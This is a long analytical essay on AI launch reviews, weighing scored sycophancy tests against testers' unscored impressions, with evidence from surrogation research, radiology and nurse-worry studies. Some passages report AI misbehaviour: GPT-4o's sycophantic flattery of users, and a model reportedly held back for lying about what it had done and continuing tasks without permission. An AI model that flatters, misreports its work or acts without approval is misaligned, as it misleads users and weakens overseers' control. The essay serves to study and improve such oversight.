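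Noticing that a known fault has become somewhat more common is much harder. Suppose an update raises the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, a developer needs about 690 scored replies from each version. A tester who reads 40 from each would expect about four sycophantic replies from the old version and six from the new one. About one time in five, the new version would produce fewer sycophantic replies than the old one, despite being worse.

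A tester who reports that a model has become "slightly more sycophantic" may well be describing chance variation, because impressions can't track such a small difference. A larger change, such as a jump from 10% to 40% of replies, can be detected with only about 32 replies per version, which a tester can read in an afternoon. Testers' impressions are also good for noticing a change in tone, because a new tone can show in nearly every reply. The change that OpenAI's testers sensed in April 2025 was roughly the kind that a few experienced people could detect without counting.

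### Whether testers can learn to be right

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein's account of those conditions is especially persuasive because they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were remarkably good.

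They concluded that an intuition is trustworthy when the situation offers cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and when the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse sees many infants and finds out within days whether a suspected infection was real. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but the market offers few reliable cues to learn.

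An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in them.

People who test AI models meet these conditions for only part of their work. A model's manner is visible in its replies, and testers who work with models every day have seen thousands of examples of it. Judging that a new version sounds different from the old one is close to recognizing that a friend sounds tired, and it requires no forecast. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal one of the marks of real expertise.

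Predicting how the model will affect its users is a different task, and testers get little practice at it, because a company may release only a handful of major versions a year and each release gives them one outcome to learn from. The feedback is also poor. If the company holds a version back, nobody finds out whether the objection was justified. If it releases the version and users complain about anything, a tester with a vague worry can easily feel vindicated. The fault in GPT-4o was obvious within days, which is unusually fast. Harm to someone's marriage or judgment could take months to appear, and the company might never hear about it.

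Kahneman and Klein call this kind of divide fractionated expertise, in which someone is skilled at one part of a job but not at another that looks similar. They give the example of a financial analyst who can judge a company's prospects well but can't tell whether its shares are underpriced. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues on tone and approval suggest that a tester could likewise be right that a model has become warmer and wrong that the warmth will hurt anyone.

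Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A tester who suspects a model of sycophancy runs a milder version of this risk. The tester may start fishing for approval, and a model that responds to the user's phrasing will then produce the expected evidence. A second tester who hasn't heard the suspicion, or who doesn't know which version of the model is which, would be a useful check.

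A company could also give its testers the practice they lack. It could hide a few deliberately faulty versions among the ordinary ones and ask the testers to write down whether something feels off before they see any scores, as the Flemish doctors did before the test results came back. The testers would quickly learn when they had been wrong, and the company would learn how often each tester misses a fault or objects to a sound model. But a company can plant only faults it has already thought of, so a tester with an excellent record on those might still miss one that nobody has imagined.

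## Whether scored checks crowd out holistic judgment

Scores crowd out holistic judgment when their presence weakens that judgment or its influence on decisions. A tester who is good at catching faults helps a company only if the tester keeps looking closely and decision-makers keep listening, and scores could interfere with either.

The GPT-4o launch came before OpenAI had a sycophancy score, so the invented team is a better case. A year after it began running its ten items on every new version, people on the team may believe that the score and sycophancy are the same thing, or they may know better but find the score easier to defend. Testers may notice less because they are checking for listed faults, or they may have less time to read conversations. Any of these could happen without the others, and most of the evidence about them comes from outside AI.

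### Mistaking the score for the quality

A manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the score on the customer survey is customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this mistake surrogation. In two experiments, they found that managers were most prone to it when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy, and less so when it depended on several.

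Paul Black and colleagues later found that managers can start to treat a measure as the goal merely because they have been given it, so tying pay to the measure may not be necessary. Outside the laboratory, Tayler and Michael Harris blame this substitution, called surrogation, for the account fraud scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, whose managers replaced the strategy of building long-term relationships with a cross-selling figure.

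Surrogation is easy to confuse with the McNamara fallacy. A person who commits the McNamara fallacy might admit that warmth is part of sycophancy but ignore it because it has no score. A person who surrogates no longer distinguishes the score from sycophancy, so if they are told that the model agrees too warmly, they answer that it can't be sycophantic because it scored nine out of ten.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how a measure can take over people's goals as well as their beliefs. Value capture happens when a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. Nguyen tells of a couple on a long European vacation who skipped the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. Only their steps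 were scored, and they probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

In a review team, the most likely form is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but make each decision by the metric. The invented team would still sincerely say that it wants a model that serves its users, but it would launch every version that scored eight or more. Nguyen contrasts this with the controlled use of a proxy, where people regularly ask whether the number still serves what they care about, and change or drop it if it doesn't. A team that can't remember when it last overruled or rewrote a test is probably not using the test this way.

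Warnings about a measure's limits may not help much. Nguyen recounts what the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found about the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Readers could easily ignore a footnote saying that the ten items don't cover warmth.

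Involving people in choosing the strategy seems to work better. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures, an error called surrogation. Unexpectedly, deliberating about the strategy did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI companies, consulting the tester about the ten items would do little, and the tester would need a say in what the team is trying to improve. Jeremiah Bentley found that letting people explain their decisions in writing also reduced surrogation, and a launch review could adopt that right away. But these studies are about business strategy, and reviewers who talk to a model every day may find it easier to remember what a score leaves out.

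### Easier to defend than an impression

Even if everyone on the invented team knows the limits of the ten items, the score may outweigh their overall judgment of the model. Whoever approves the launch may have to justify it to executives, journalists or a court, none of whom spent the afternoon with the model. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argues that numbers meet a demand for objectivity and that institutions can use them to gain legitimacy.

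Some benefits and harms are much easier to put into numbers than others. Nguyen (2024), in *The Limits of Data*, gives the example of a planned overpass whose supporters can fairly easily produce data on faster traffic. Its opponents struggle to produce data on the loss of a city's beauty or the division of a neighborhood, so they may seem to have no evidence even if they are right.

A demand for reasons can also change what experts do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that people who have to account for themselves in public will hide their real reasons and offer more acceptable ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the harm can be worse, because experts may stop acting on reasons that outsiders can't follow.

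A tester who is uneasy about a whole afternoon of testing might present a single failed item as the objection, because people at the launch meeting will accept a failed item. This gets the concern discussed, but the team may then fix the item and consider the matter closed. Another tester might say nothing, having learned that "it feels off" persuades nobody. A company could check for this silence by comparing the notes testers write on their own with what they say at the meeting. If the notes are full of worries that the testers never raise there, the testers still notice faults but have stopped trying to argue for their concerns.

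Simple measures can do harm because outsiders understand them. For much of its existence, the watchdog Charity Navigator judged charities mainly by their overhead, the money they spent on staff and administration. Low overhead seemed like a sensible measure at first glance, and donors rarely examined it more closely. Nguyen describes how charities competed for better ratings by cutting these costs until they had too few people to work effectively.

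Requiring experts to give reasons also protects people from bad experts. Nguyen accepts that it exposes bias and error, and thinks it is most justified when the experts are likely to be biased and the people checking them are careful. Testers' impressions need some of this checking because an expert can apply a private standard without saying so, as one of the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did.

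Nguyen's argument is also mainly about explaining expert decisions to the public, which is the hardest case. Colleagues who have used the model can understand a remark like "it used to tell me when a paragraph was bad". A company could therefore have decision-makers spend an hour with the new version before they discuss the scores.

### What people miss while they count

In a 2013 experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. The last set of images contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Of the 24 radiologists, 20 missed it, and more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*). All 25 people without medical training missed it too. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible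 while concentrating on another task.

Overlooking a gorilla may even be a sign of skill, because it is irrelevant to a diagnosis. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They think the analysts were filtering out what didn't matter for the match.

That defense doesn't work for a tumor. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues had 50 radiologists mark lung nodules in seven scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across. When the researchers asked directly whether that scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 said no. More may have missed the mass, because three of the 17 who said yes had just said that the scan didn't look different from the others and contained no other medical finding.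 The radiologists who missed the mass found about as many nodules as those who saw it, and had about as much experience.

In a second study, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and gave them a list of possible findings that included a breast mass. Only one radiologist missed the mass. This is a good argument for broad checklists, but it doesn't show what the 30 would have done about an abnormality that wasn't on the list. A tester is in that situation when a model has a fault that the test form doesn't cover.

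The closest comparison to scoring a model is an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues include in their review. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the center. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, while the others had no particular task.

| | Counting movements | Only watching |
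|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swab at the edge | 8% (3 of 39) | 47% (16 of 34) |
| Noticed the suture in the center | 90% (35 of 39) | 91% (31 of 34) |

Counting made people much worse at noticing the swab but hardly affected whether they saw the suture. The warmth of a reply may be more like the suture, because it is in the same sentences a grader has to read for facts. Something that builds up over a long conversation is more like the swab, and a person who marks one reply at a time could easily overlook it.

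These studies have weaknesses as evidence about crowding out. Hults and colleagues point out that many of them, including the ones on the breast mass and the swab, contained two unexpected things, and a person who spots one may start looking for others. How often people notice unexpected things also varies between professions. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Nearly all of this research uses pictures, while people who test chatbots mostly read text.

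**Can a passed check free attention?** If a program has already checked a model's facts, a tester can stop looking for factual errors and concentrate on everything else. The surgeons who had nothing to count did notice more. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 article, recommends checklists to radiologists as one protection against inattention but doesn't test this advice.

Other research suggests that people don't always use the attention they save. In another study from the review, Marcus and colleagues had medical students and junior doctors look for an aneurysm in a model head. Image guidance made them faster and more precise, but 14 of the 40 people with guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with 9 of the 10 without guidance. The guidance also gave them more to look at, which a passed check would not do, so this is only indirect evidence against the idea.

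A company could measure the effect on its own testers. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave physicians four written radiology reports and hid something unexpected in one, either an out-of-place medical finding or a line from the television show *Doctor Who*. The company could likewise plant an odd exchange in a few transcripts and check whether testers with a scoring form mention it less often than testers without one. If they do, the company could add a reviewer with a different task and different expectations, as Hults and colleagues suggest. Telling people to be more careful is less promising, since neither experience nor general mental ability reliably predicts who will notice something truly unexpected.

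### Where the hours go

Scored checks could take up the time testers need for holistic judgment, even if they don't weaken testers' powers of attention. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues describe the general problem of work in which some results are easier to measure than others. Factory managers can count how many items a worker produces but may be unable to measure their quality, and most of the skills that teachers are supposed to improve are hard to measure objectively. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic analysis in 1991. If an employer rewards only the part of a job that it can measure, workers have reason to put less effort into the rest.

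American law schools pursued different missions before *US News & World Report* began ranking them, according to research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder that Nguyen summarizes. Some trained corporate lawyers, while others served poor communities nearby. The ranking formula ignored most of these differences. A school that stuck to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools began to focus on incoming students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

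Many prospective law students seemed to adopt the rankings as their own idea of a good school. Administrators, in contrast, would have had to follow the rankings even if their own values stayed the same, as Nguyen notes. So a company could stop its staff from mistaking the scores for the quality they measure, which is called surrogation, and still lose its open-ended reading of model outputs if managers ask every month about the scores and never about the reading.

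Suppose the invented team spends 60 hours on open-ended reading before each launch, enough for 300 conversations at 12 minutes each. Over the next year it adds five scored tests. Each takes ten hours per launch to run, maintain and investigate, and those hours come out of the reading, which leaves time for only 50 conversations. If an unlisted fault occurs in 1 of every 200 conversations, the chance that the readers encounter it falls from 78% to 22%, even though they are as perceptive as before and still consider reading important.

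Of the four ways that scores might weaken judgment, this is the easiest to detect, since a company only has to record how people spend their time. It is harder to decide how much reading is enough. A scored test can be the better use of the next ten hours if nobody has yet checked for an obvious fault, and some of the reading it replaces may have revealed very little. The loss becomes serious when a new test measures nearly the same thing as an existing one.

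### How scoring can sharpen judgment

The best evidence that scoring can help people judge is the criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where nine developers revised their criteria as they graded. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Two participants graded before choosing any criteria. One of them did so because it seemed to require the least thinking, but later said that grading had brought out rules they could not have extracted from the prompt. Another participant, who had skipped this early grading, said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

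A list can also make up for the limits of memory. Three participants struggled to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted the tool to ask about them one by one. Several trusted a program more than themselves to check things like word counts. *Who Validates the Validators?* also cites earlier research in which people without scores threw out a good prompt after seeing it fail once, a mistake that more counting could help prevent.

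But in the same study, only one developer went row by row through the table showing how every check had marked each of 100 outputs. The others mostly looked for outputs that a check had failed, to see whether the failure was deserved. This is a good way to find checks that are too strict, but it won't find bad outputs that passed. In the invented test, the reply that gushes for three paragraphs and then mentions the lease would pass, and a team with these habits would probably miss it.

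The study and the research on surrogation may cover different stages of a test's use. The nine developers were building checks, so they had to look at outputs and decide what was wrong with them, while the managers in the surrogation research worked with measures of a strategy. If this explanation is right, writing the ten items would sharpen the colleague's idea of sycophancy, but people who join the team a year later and see only the monthly score would not get that benefit. The company could provide it by having each new reviewer grade 20 replies by hand before looking at any scores, and by letting new reviewers propose changes to the rule.

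This would also bring the team closer to using a proxy in a controlled way. Nguyen doesn't want people to abandon metrics. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Nguyen describes two fantasies, that a metric can capture everything important and that people can get rid of metrics altogether, and admits to having once believed the second.

### What AI developers' decisions suggest

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI calls its offline evaluations "a proxy" for how useful a model is and says that hands-on testing involves "judgment and taste". This is much how a team in control of its scores would describe them. Yet the company chose to launch because of positive signals from users. That could be application capture, where the company let the proxy settle the decision even though everyone knew it was a proxy. The company could also have weighed the evidence honestly and made the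 wrong decision, and we can't tell which happened from a single launch.

That decision is better explained by how hard it is to defend an impression, since a concern with no stated reason is hard to weigh against a chart of user preferences. Narrowed attention explains it poorly, because the testers noticed a change that no test covered.

OpenAI's account suggests that scores don't always push judgment aside. The company says that hands-on testing had always influenced final decisions about high-level safety and red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Safety was also the area where OpenAI had formal tests that could block a launch. Hands-on testing seems to have counted least for tone and personality, which had a less formal process. If scores weakened judgment wherever they appeared, one would expect it to have counted least for safety. The likely reason is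 that OpenAI had already decided that safety problems were serious enough to stop a launch, and then listened to anyone who found one. This is the company's own description, written while explaining a failure, so it deserves some caution.

OpenAI promised afterward to let qualitative concerns block launches, but the sycophancy results it published for GPT-5 that August were numbers. The company had turned a felt problem into a scored one, but readers can learn little from the results about how much influence its testers had. Public documents are written for outsiders, so they would contain mostly numbers even if a tester's unease had delayed the release by a month. A company also has little reason to announce that it nearly launched a bad model.

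In the spring of 2026, users' complaints led Anthropic to restore the higher reasoning effort in Claude Code, which is a clearer case of unscored concerns changing a decision. However, those complaints came from customers after release, so they carried a commercial pressure that a tester's doubts don't. If Anthropic keeps its promises to test more broadly and have its staff use the product more in their everyday work, scoring and hands-on experience will have grown together.

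Automated audits now cover far more conversations than people could read. OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million ordinary conversations, which would take one person 54 years to read at five minutes each and 2,000 hours a year. Most of this work didn't replace human reading, because nobody would have done it. The risk is that if an audit finds nothing new, a manager may reasonably ask why the company still pays people to read a few hundred conversations. The answer depends on whether those readers notice things the audit misses.

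### How a company could find out

A company that keeps good records could compare how often testers' concerns changed a launch decision before and after it introduced a score for the same problem. A drop alone would be weak evidence that the score had crowded out testers' judgment, because the score may have led developers to fix the fault, leaving testers with less to complain about. Testers' concerns could also change fewer decisions because the model improved for other reasons or because experienced testers left.

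An experiment with planted faults would avoid this difficulty. The company would give some versions of a model a fault that no test item covers, such as praise that grows over a long conversation, and mix them with ordinary versions. It would choose at random which reviews include the scores and the scoring form, and give testers the same amount of time in every review. Any difference in how often testers catch the fault would then come from the scores, not from a lack of time.

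A small experiment can detect a large effect. Suppose testers catch the unlisted fault in 50% of reviews without scores and 30% of reviews with them. The company would need about 93 reviews of faulty versions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Ten testers could cover both groups with 19 reviews each, plus the reviews of ordinary versions, though the company should plan for somewhat more because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take well over a thousand reviews per group, which few companies could manage.

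Decision-makers need a separate test, since they could ignore a concern that the testers had caught. The company could show them a tester's written complaint about warmth, along with the usual evidence about a new version. For half of them, chosen at random, it would add a good score from the ten items. Those items can't detect warmth, so the score shouldn't affect how seriously they take the complaint. If the decision-makers who see the score are less willing to investigate, the difference shows how much an irrelevant number reduces the weight they give the tester's judgment.

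## When an unscored concern should outweigh a good score

A good score and a tester's unease are both evidence about whether the new version of a model has a fault. It is more useful to ask how much more or less likely each would be if the fault were there than to argue, as people at a launch meeting easily can, about which kind of evidence is better.

### Three objections and a clean score

Suppose one in five of the invented team's new versions has a serious fault. On the scored test, 95% of sound versions and 70% of faulty ones get a clean score. Ten testers, working separately, also try each version, and each objects to 30% of faulty versions and 10% of sound ones. The latest version gets a clean score, but three testers object.

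Out of 1,000 new versions, 200 would be faulty and 800 sound, and 140 of the faulty versions and 760 of the sound ones would get a clean score. Among those with a clean score, exactly three of the ten testers would object to 26.7% of the faulty versions and 5.7% of the sound ones, or about 37 faulty and 44 sound. The latest version therefore has about a 46% chance of being faulty.

The clean score alone would have lowered the chance of a fault from 20% to 16%, so the objections change the estimate much more than the score does. The seven testers who didn't object matter too, since a team that counted only the three objections would put the chance of a fault at 83%. With only one objection the chance would be 5%, because even a sound version draws one objection on average.

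Whether a 46% chance of a fault justifies holding the release depends on how the harm from releasing a faulty version compares with the harm from needlessly delaying a sound one. Holding is the better choice when 0.46 times the first harm is more than 0.54 times the second, which means the first must be more than about 1.2 times the second. A model that encourages sick people to stop their medication easily meets that condition, but one that gushes a little might not, especially if the update also fixes a security problem.

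### What changes the answer

Real teams don't know these percentages, so they should check which ones matter most. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the clean score and the three objections the same.

| | Chance of a fault | Hold if a faulty release costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 46% | 1.2 needless delays |
| The test doesn't cover the concern | 54% | 0.9 |
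| The test would catch the fault nine times in ten | 11% | 8.2 |
| Two of the objectors only repeated the other's view | 9% | 10.5 |
| Each tester objects to 20% of sound versions | 20% | 4.1 |

If the test doesn't cover the concern, the team should ignore its clean result when weighing that concern. But a clean result from a test that would almost always catch the suspected fault should outweigh three objections, unless the fault is very harmful.

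Testers who talk to one another can make a weak case look strong. If one of ten testers remarks over lunch that the model seems fawning and two others then report the same thing, the team has only one independent objection. Conversation can also hide a fault. If the other seven said nothing because a manager had already praised the new version, their silence is weak evidence that the model is fine. The team can guard against both errors by collecting written verdicts before anyone discusses the model or sees its score.

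The last row describes a picky panel, whose testers object to a fifth of sound versions. With such a panel, three objections and a clean score together leave the chance of a fault unchanged. A company can't tell a picky panel from a perceptive one unless it records how often each tester objects and what happens afterward.

A fault that is easy to reverse is no less likely to occur, but releasing it does less harm. This is a good reason to launch some doubtful updates, provided that someone would notice the fault quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some harm remains even after a company restores the old model, for example if a user has ended a friendship on the new model's advice. Releasing to a few users first also limits the damage, but it may not reveal the fault. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release of this kind, and its results were good.

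### Three rules for deciding

A company should decide before a launch when an unscored concern will outweigh a good score, because people who want a model released will tend to favor whichever evidence supports releasing it.

If release depends only on scores, every model has to meet the same standard. A manager can't approve a friend's project or delay a rival's because of a feeling, and anyone with a worry has a strong reason to turn it into a test. The decision is also quick and repeatable. But a manager following this rule would release the version that has a 46% chance of being faulty, and would do so even if all ten testers had objected.

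Giving every expert a veto protects the one who has seen something the others missed. If a fault appears only in long conversations about religion, perhaps one tester in ten will find it, and the other nine shouldn't be able to outvote that tester. But a veto would also block 65% of sound versions, because at least one of the ten testers would object to each of them. It would let one person's taste shape a product for millions of people without explanation, and a tester could use it to favor one team over another. It might also make testers less likely to speak up, because few people want to stop a launch over a feeling they can't explain.

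A company could instead let a concern trigger an investigation with a deadline. Testers could then speak up on weak evidence, since a false alarm would waste days instead of weeks. They wouldn't need to justify the feeling that started the investigation, but the investigators would have to produce transcripts that other people can read and dispute.

Of 1,000 versions, 900 get a clean score, and 140 of those are faulty. The next table compares the rules for these 900 versions. An investigation counts as a loss of 1 unit, a needless delay as 10 and a faulty release as 30. Investigators find 80% of real faults and wrongly report a fault in 10% of sound versions. If they find nothing, the team releases the version.

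| Rule | Faulty versions released | Sound versions held | Investigations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone decide | 140 | 0 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Any tester can veto | 4 | 495 | 0 | 5,070 |
| One objection triggers an investigation | 31 | 50 | 631 | 2,060 |
| Two objections trigger one | 45 | 20 | 320 | 1,860 |
| Three objections trigger one | 71 | 5 | 140 | 2,320 |

With these figures, investigating after two objections does the least harm, and any of the three triggers is much better than scores alone or a veto. A veto is best when a faulty release does more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless delay, as it might if the fault leads to deaths. Letting scores alone decide is best only when a faulty release does less than about three tenths as much harm as a needless delay.

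These results depend heavily on how good the investigation is. For the version with three objections, the expected loss is 13.8 if the team releases the model immediately, 5.4 if it holds the model, and 4.3 if it investigates. If investigators would find only 30% of real faults, investigating and then releasing the model whenever they find nothing would have an expected loss of 11.2, about twice that of holding it. A team under pressure could easily spend two days rerunning the old test and then declare the concern answered. To prevent this, the company should have people outside the launch team investigate, start them with the tester's own conversations, and decide beforehand what happens if they run out of time.

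Delay is still a risk, because a determined objector could raise one vague worry after another. Limiting each release to one investigation, unless someone brings new transcripts, would prevent most of this delay.

### Nurses who worry about a patient with good numbers

AI companies have provided few public examples of an unscored concern outweighing a good score. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own researchers had concerns. But the model had also done poorly on alignment tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI therefore didn't have to choose between its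 researchers' concerns and a good score.

Hospitals decide every day whether a concern should outweigh a good score. Many use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. A nurse or a parent may be worried about a patient whose score is fine.

In England, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began introducing in 2024, patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff can ask for a different team to do the review. The call prompts a review but doesn't by itself move the patient to intensive care or change the treatment.

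NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives results for 13,481 calls. Reviewers judged that 4,336 (32%) concerned acute deterioration. From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the early warning score would have prompted action without the call. In 1,816 (81%) of the 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score, that score was too low to prompt action. In 69% of those calls, the review led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

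These patients needed help despite acceptable scores, and a worried tester claims the same about a model. But the 81% covers only calls that reviewers had classed as deterioration. Across all calls, fewer than one in five led to a transfer or a change in treatment for deterioration. No one knows how many of these patients the ward staff would have helped a little later without a call. NHS England advises caution with the figures because it collected them to manage the program, not to compare ways of detecting illness.

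False alarms have been manageable so far. In March 2026 there were 1,180 calls, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month. More than a third of the calls that weren't about deterioration uncovered another clinical problem, such as delayed medication. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), a pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts needed no extra clinical staff, although it received only 69 calls in about six months.

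Reviewers confirmed deterioration in 60% of calls from staff, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients. But families called so much more often that they accounted for about two thirds of the confirmed cases. An AI company that acted on concerns from its expert testers but discounted those from its users would have fewer false alarms, but it could miss most of the real faults.

An open trigger can attract concerns it wasn't meant for. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a similar local service that for years received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient. As more people heard of Martha's Rule, they also began calling about complaints and waiting times. Access can also be uneven. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that people with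 a higher education were four times as likely to know about the scheme, and that isolated patients and those with language difficulties faced barriers to using it. In a company, confident testers may likewise trigger most of the investigations, even if quieter ones notice just as many problems.

At a Mayo Clinic hospital in Minnesota, nurses rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed, without having to give a reason. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports these ratings for 3,185 patients. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the ratings confirmed 380 of them (77%). Nurses with more than a year of experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses.

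On an ordinary day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After the highest worry rating, a 4, the chance was 5.8%, about 38 times as high. The nurses' own calls for help may have caused some of this increase by leading to transfers. Even so, about 94% of patients with that rating did not go to intensive care within a day. A rating of 4 is therefore a very good reason to examine a patient, but not to transfer them automatically.

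When a nurse's worry rating rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other clinician 98% of the time, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. The nurses had raised their concern, but no rule required anyone to examine the patient.

Many hospitals have such a rule. They let staff call a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, because of worry alone. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,634 rapid response calls at a hospital in São Paulo. Nurses made 27% of the calls when the patient had no abnormal vital sign. Of those patients, 40% went on to intensive care, compared with 50% of patients whose vital signs alone had prompted the call. The nurses may have called early enough to prevent some transfers, or their patients may have been less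 sick to begin with. In either case, 40% is too high to dismiss the nurses' worry.

It is harder to show that responding to worry saves lives. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a randomized trial in 23 Australian hospitals that found no significant benefit from introducing such teams. The trial may have been too small, and its hospitals made only 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. The single hospital in the surgery study did see fewer deaths. It had prepared for a year, compared with four months in the trial, and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients. A right to raise concerns may achieve little if people rarely use it.

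The strongest evidence comes from a project that turned nurses' concern into a score. Worried nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) trained a program to detect these habits in hospital records and show the whole care team a green, yellow or red risk level. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* reports what happened when 74 hospital units were randomly assigned to see the risk level or continue as usual. Patients in the units that saw it had a 35.6% lower risk of death. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% in those units and 0.95% in the others, or about one death avoided for every 250 patients.

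Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9% in the same units, perhaps because staff acted sooner. Acting on concern did not reduce every use of resources, and a hospital that judged the system only by those transfers would have thought it harmful.

This trial supports an unusual kind of scoring. The program picked up the traces that nurses' concern left in their work, including concern they might never have voiced, instead of replacing that concern with a list of symptoms chosen beforehand. An AI company could try something similar by recording which replies testers reread, which prompts they repeat and where they stop to write a note. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work for detecting faults in a model.

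### What to keep with a scored test

Even a company with a good rule for handling concerns will turn many of them into scored tests, and the people who read the scores a year later may never have met the tester. Keeping a short record with the test would preserve more of the original concern. For the ten sycophancy items, the record might look like this:

| Entry | For the ten items |
|---|---|
| Original complaint | "It agrees with me too warmly." The tester had discussed a cover letter, a quarrel with a sister and a cousin's restaurant. |
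| Not covered | Warmth, excessive praise, personal quarrels, build-up over a conversation, memory, users who are upset |
| Ask again | The same tester, on March 1 and before each launch, without showing them the score |

The complaint should be recorded in the tester's own words, because any paraphrase is an interpretation. A new colleague who read "sycophancy" would look for factual errors again, while one who read "too warmly" might wonder why none of the test items measures warmth. The transcripts from that afternoon should be kept with the complaint, since the tester may not have known which part of the conversation caused the feeling.

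The list of what the test doesn't cover needs to affect decisions, or people will ignore it. The company could bar anyone from using the score to answer a concern about anything on the list. If praise is on the list and a tester complains about it, the team then has to leave the clean score out of its reasoning, as in the row of the first table where the test doesn't cover the concern. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI made a related promise to explain the known limitations of even incremental updates. Those are limits of the model, though, and a reader also needs to know the limits of the tests.

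The date matters because people often don't volunteer a worry, particularly if they have raised it before. Under Martha's Rule, staff are supposed to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Among the calls about deterioration where staff had asked, the patient's answer prompted 24%, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Some of these patients might have said nothing if staff hadn't asked.

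The testers who complained should judge the new version, because only they can say whether it still does what bothered them. They may have grown used to the problem, so the company should give them the old and new versions side by side without labels and ask an open question before mentioning the complaint. If the score has risen from six to ten but a tester still finds the new version too warm, the team should reopen the test and start again from the transcripts.
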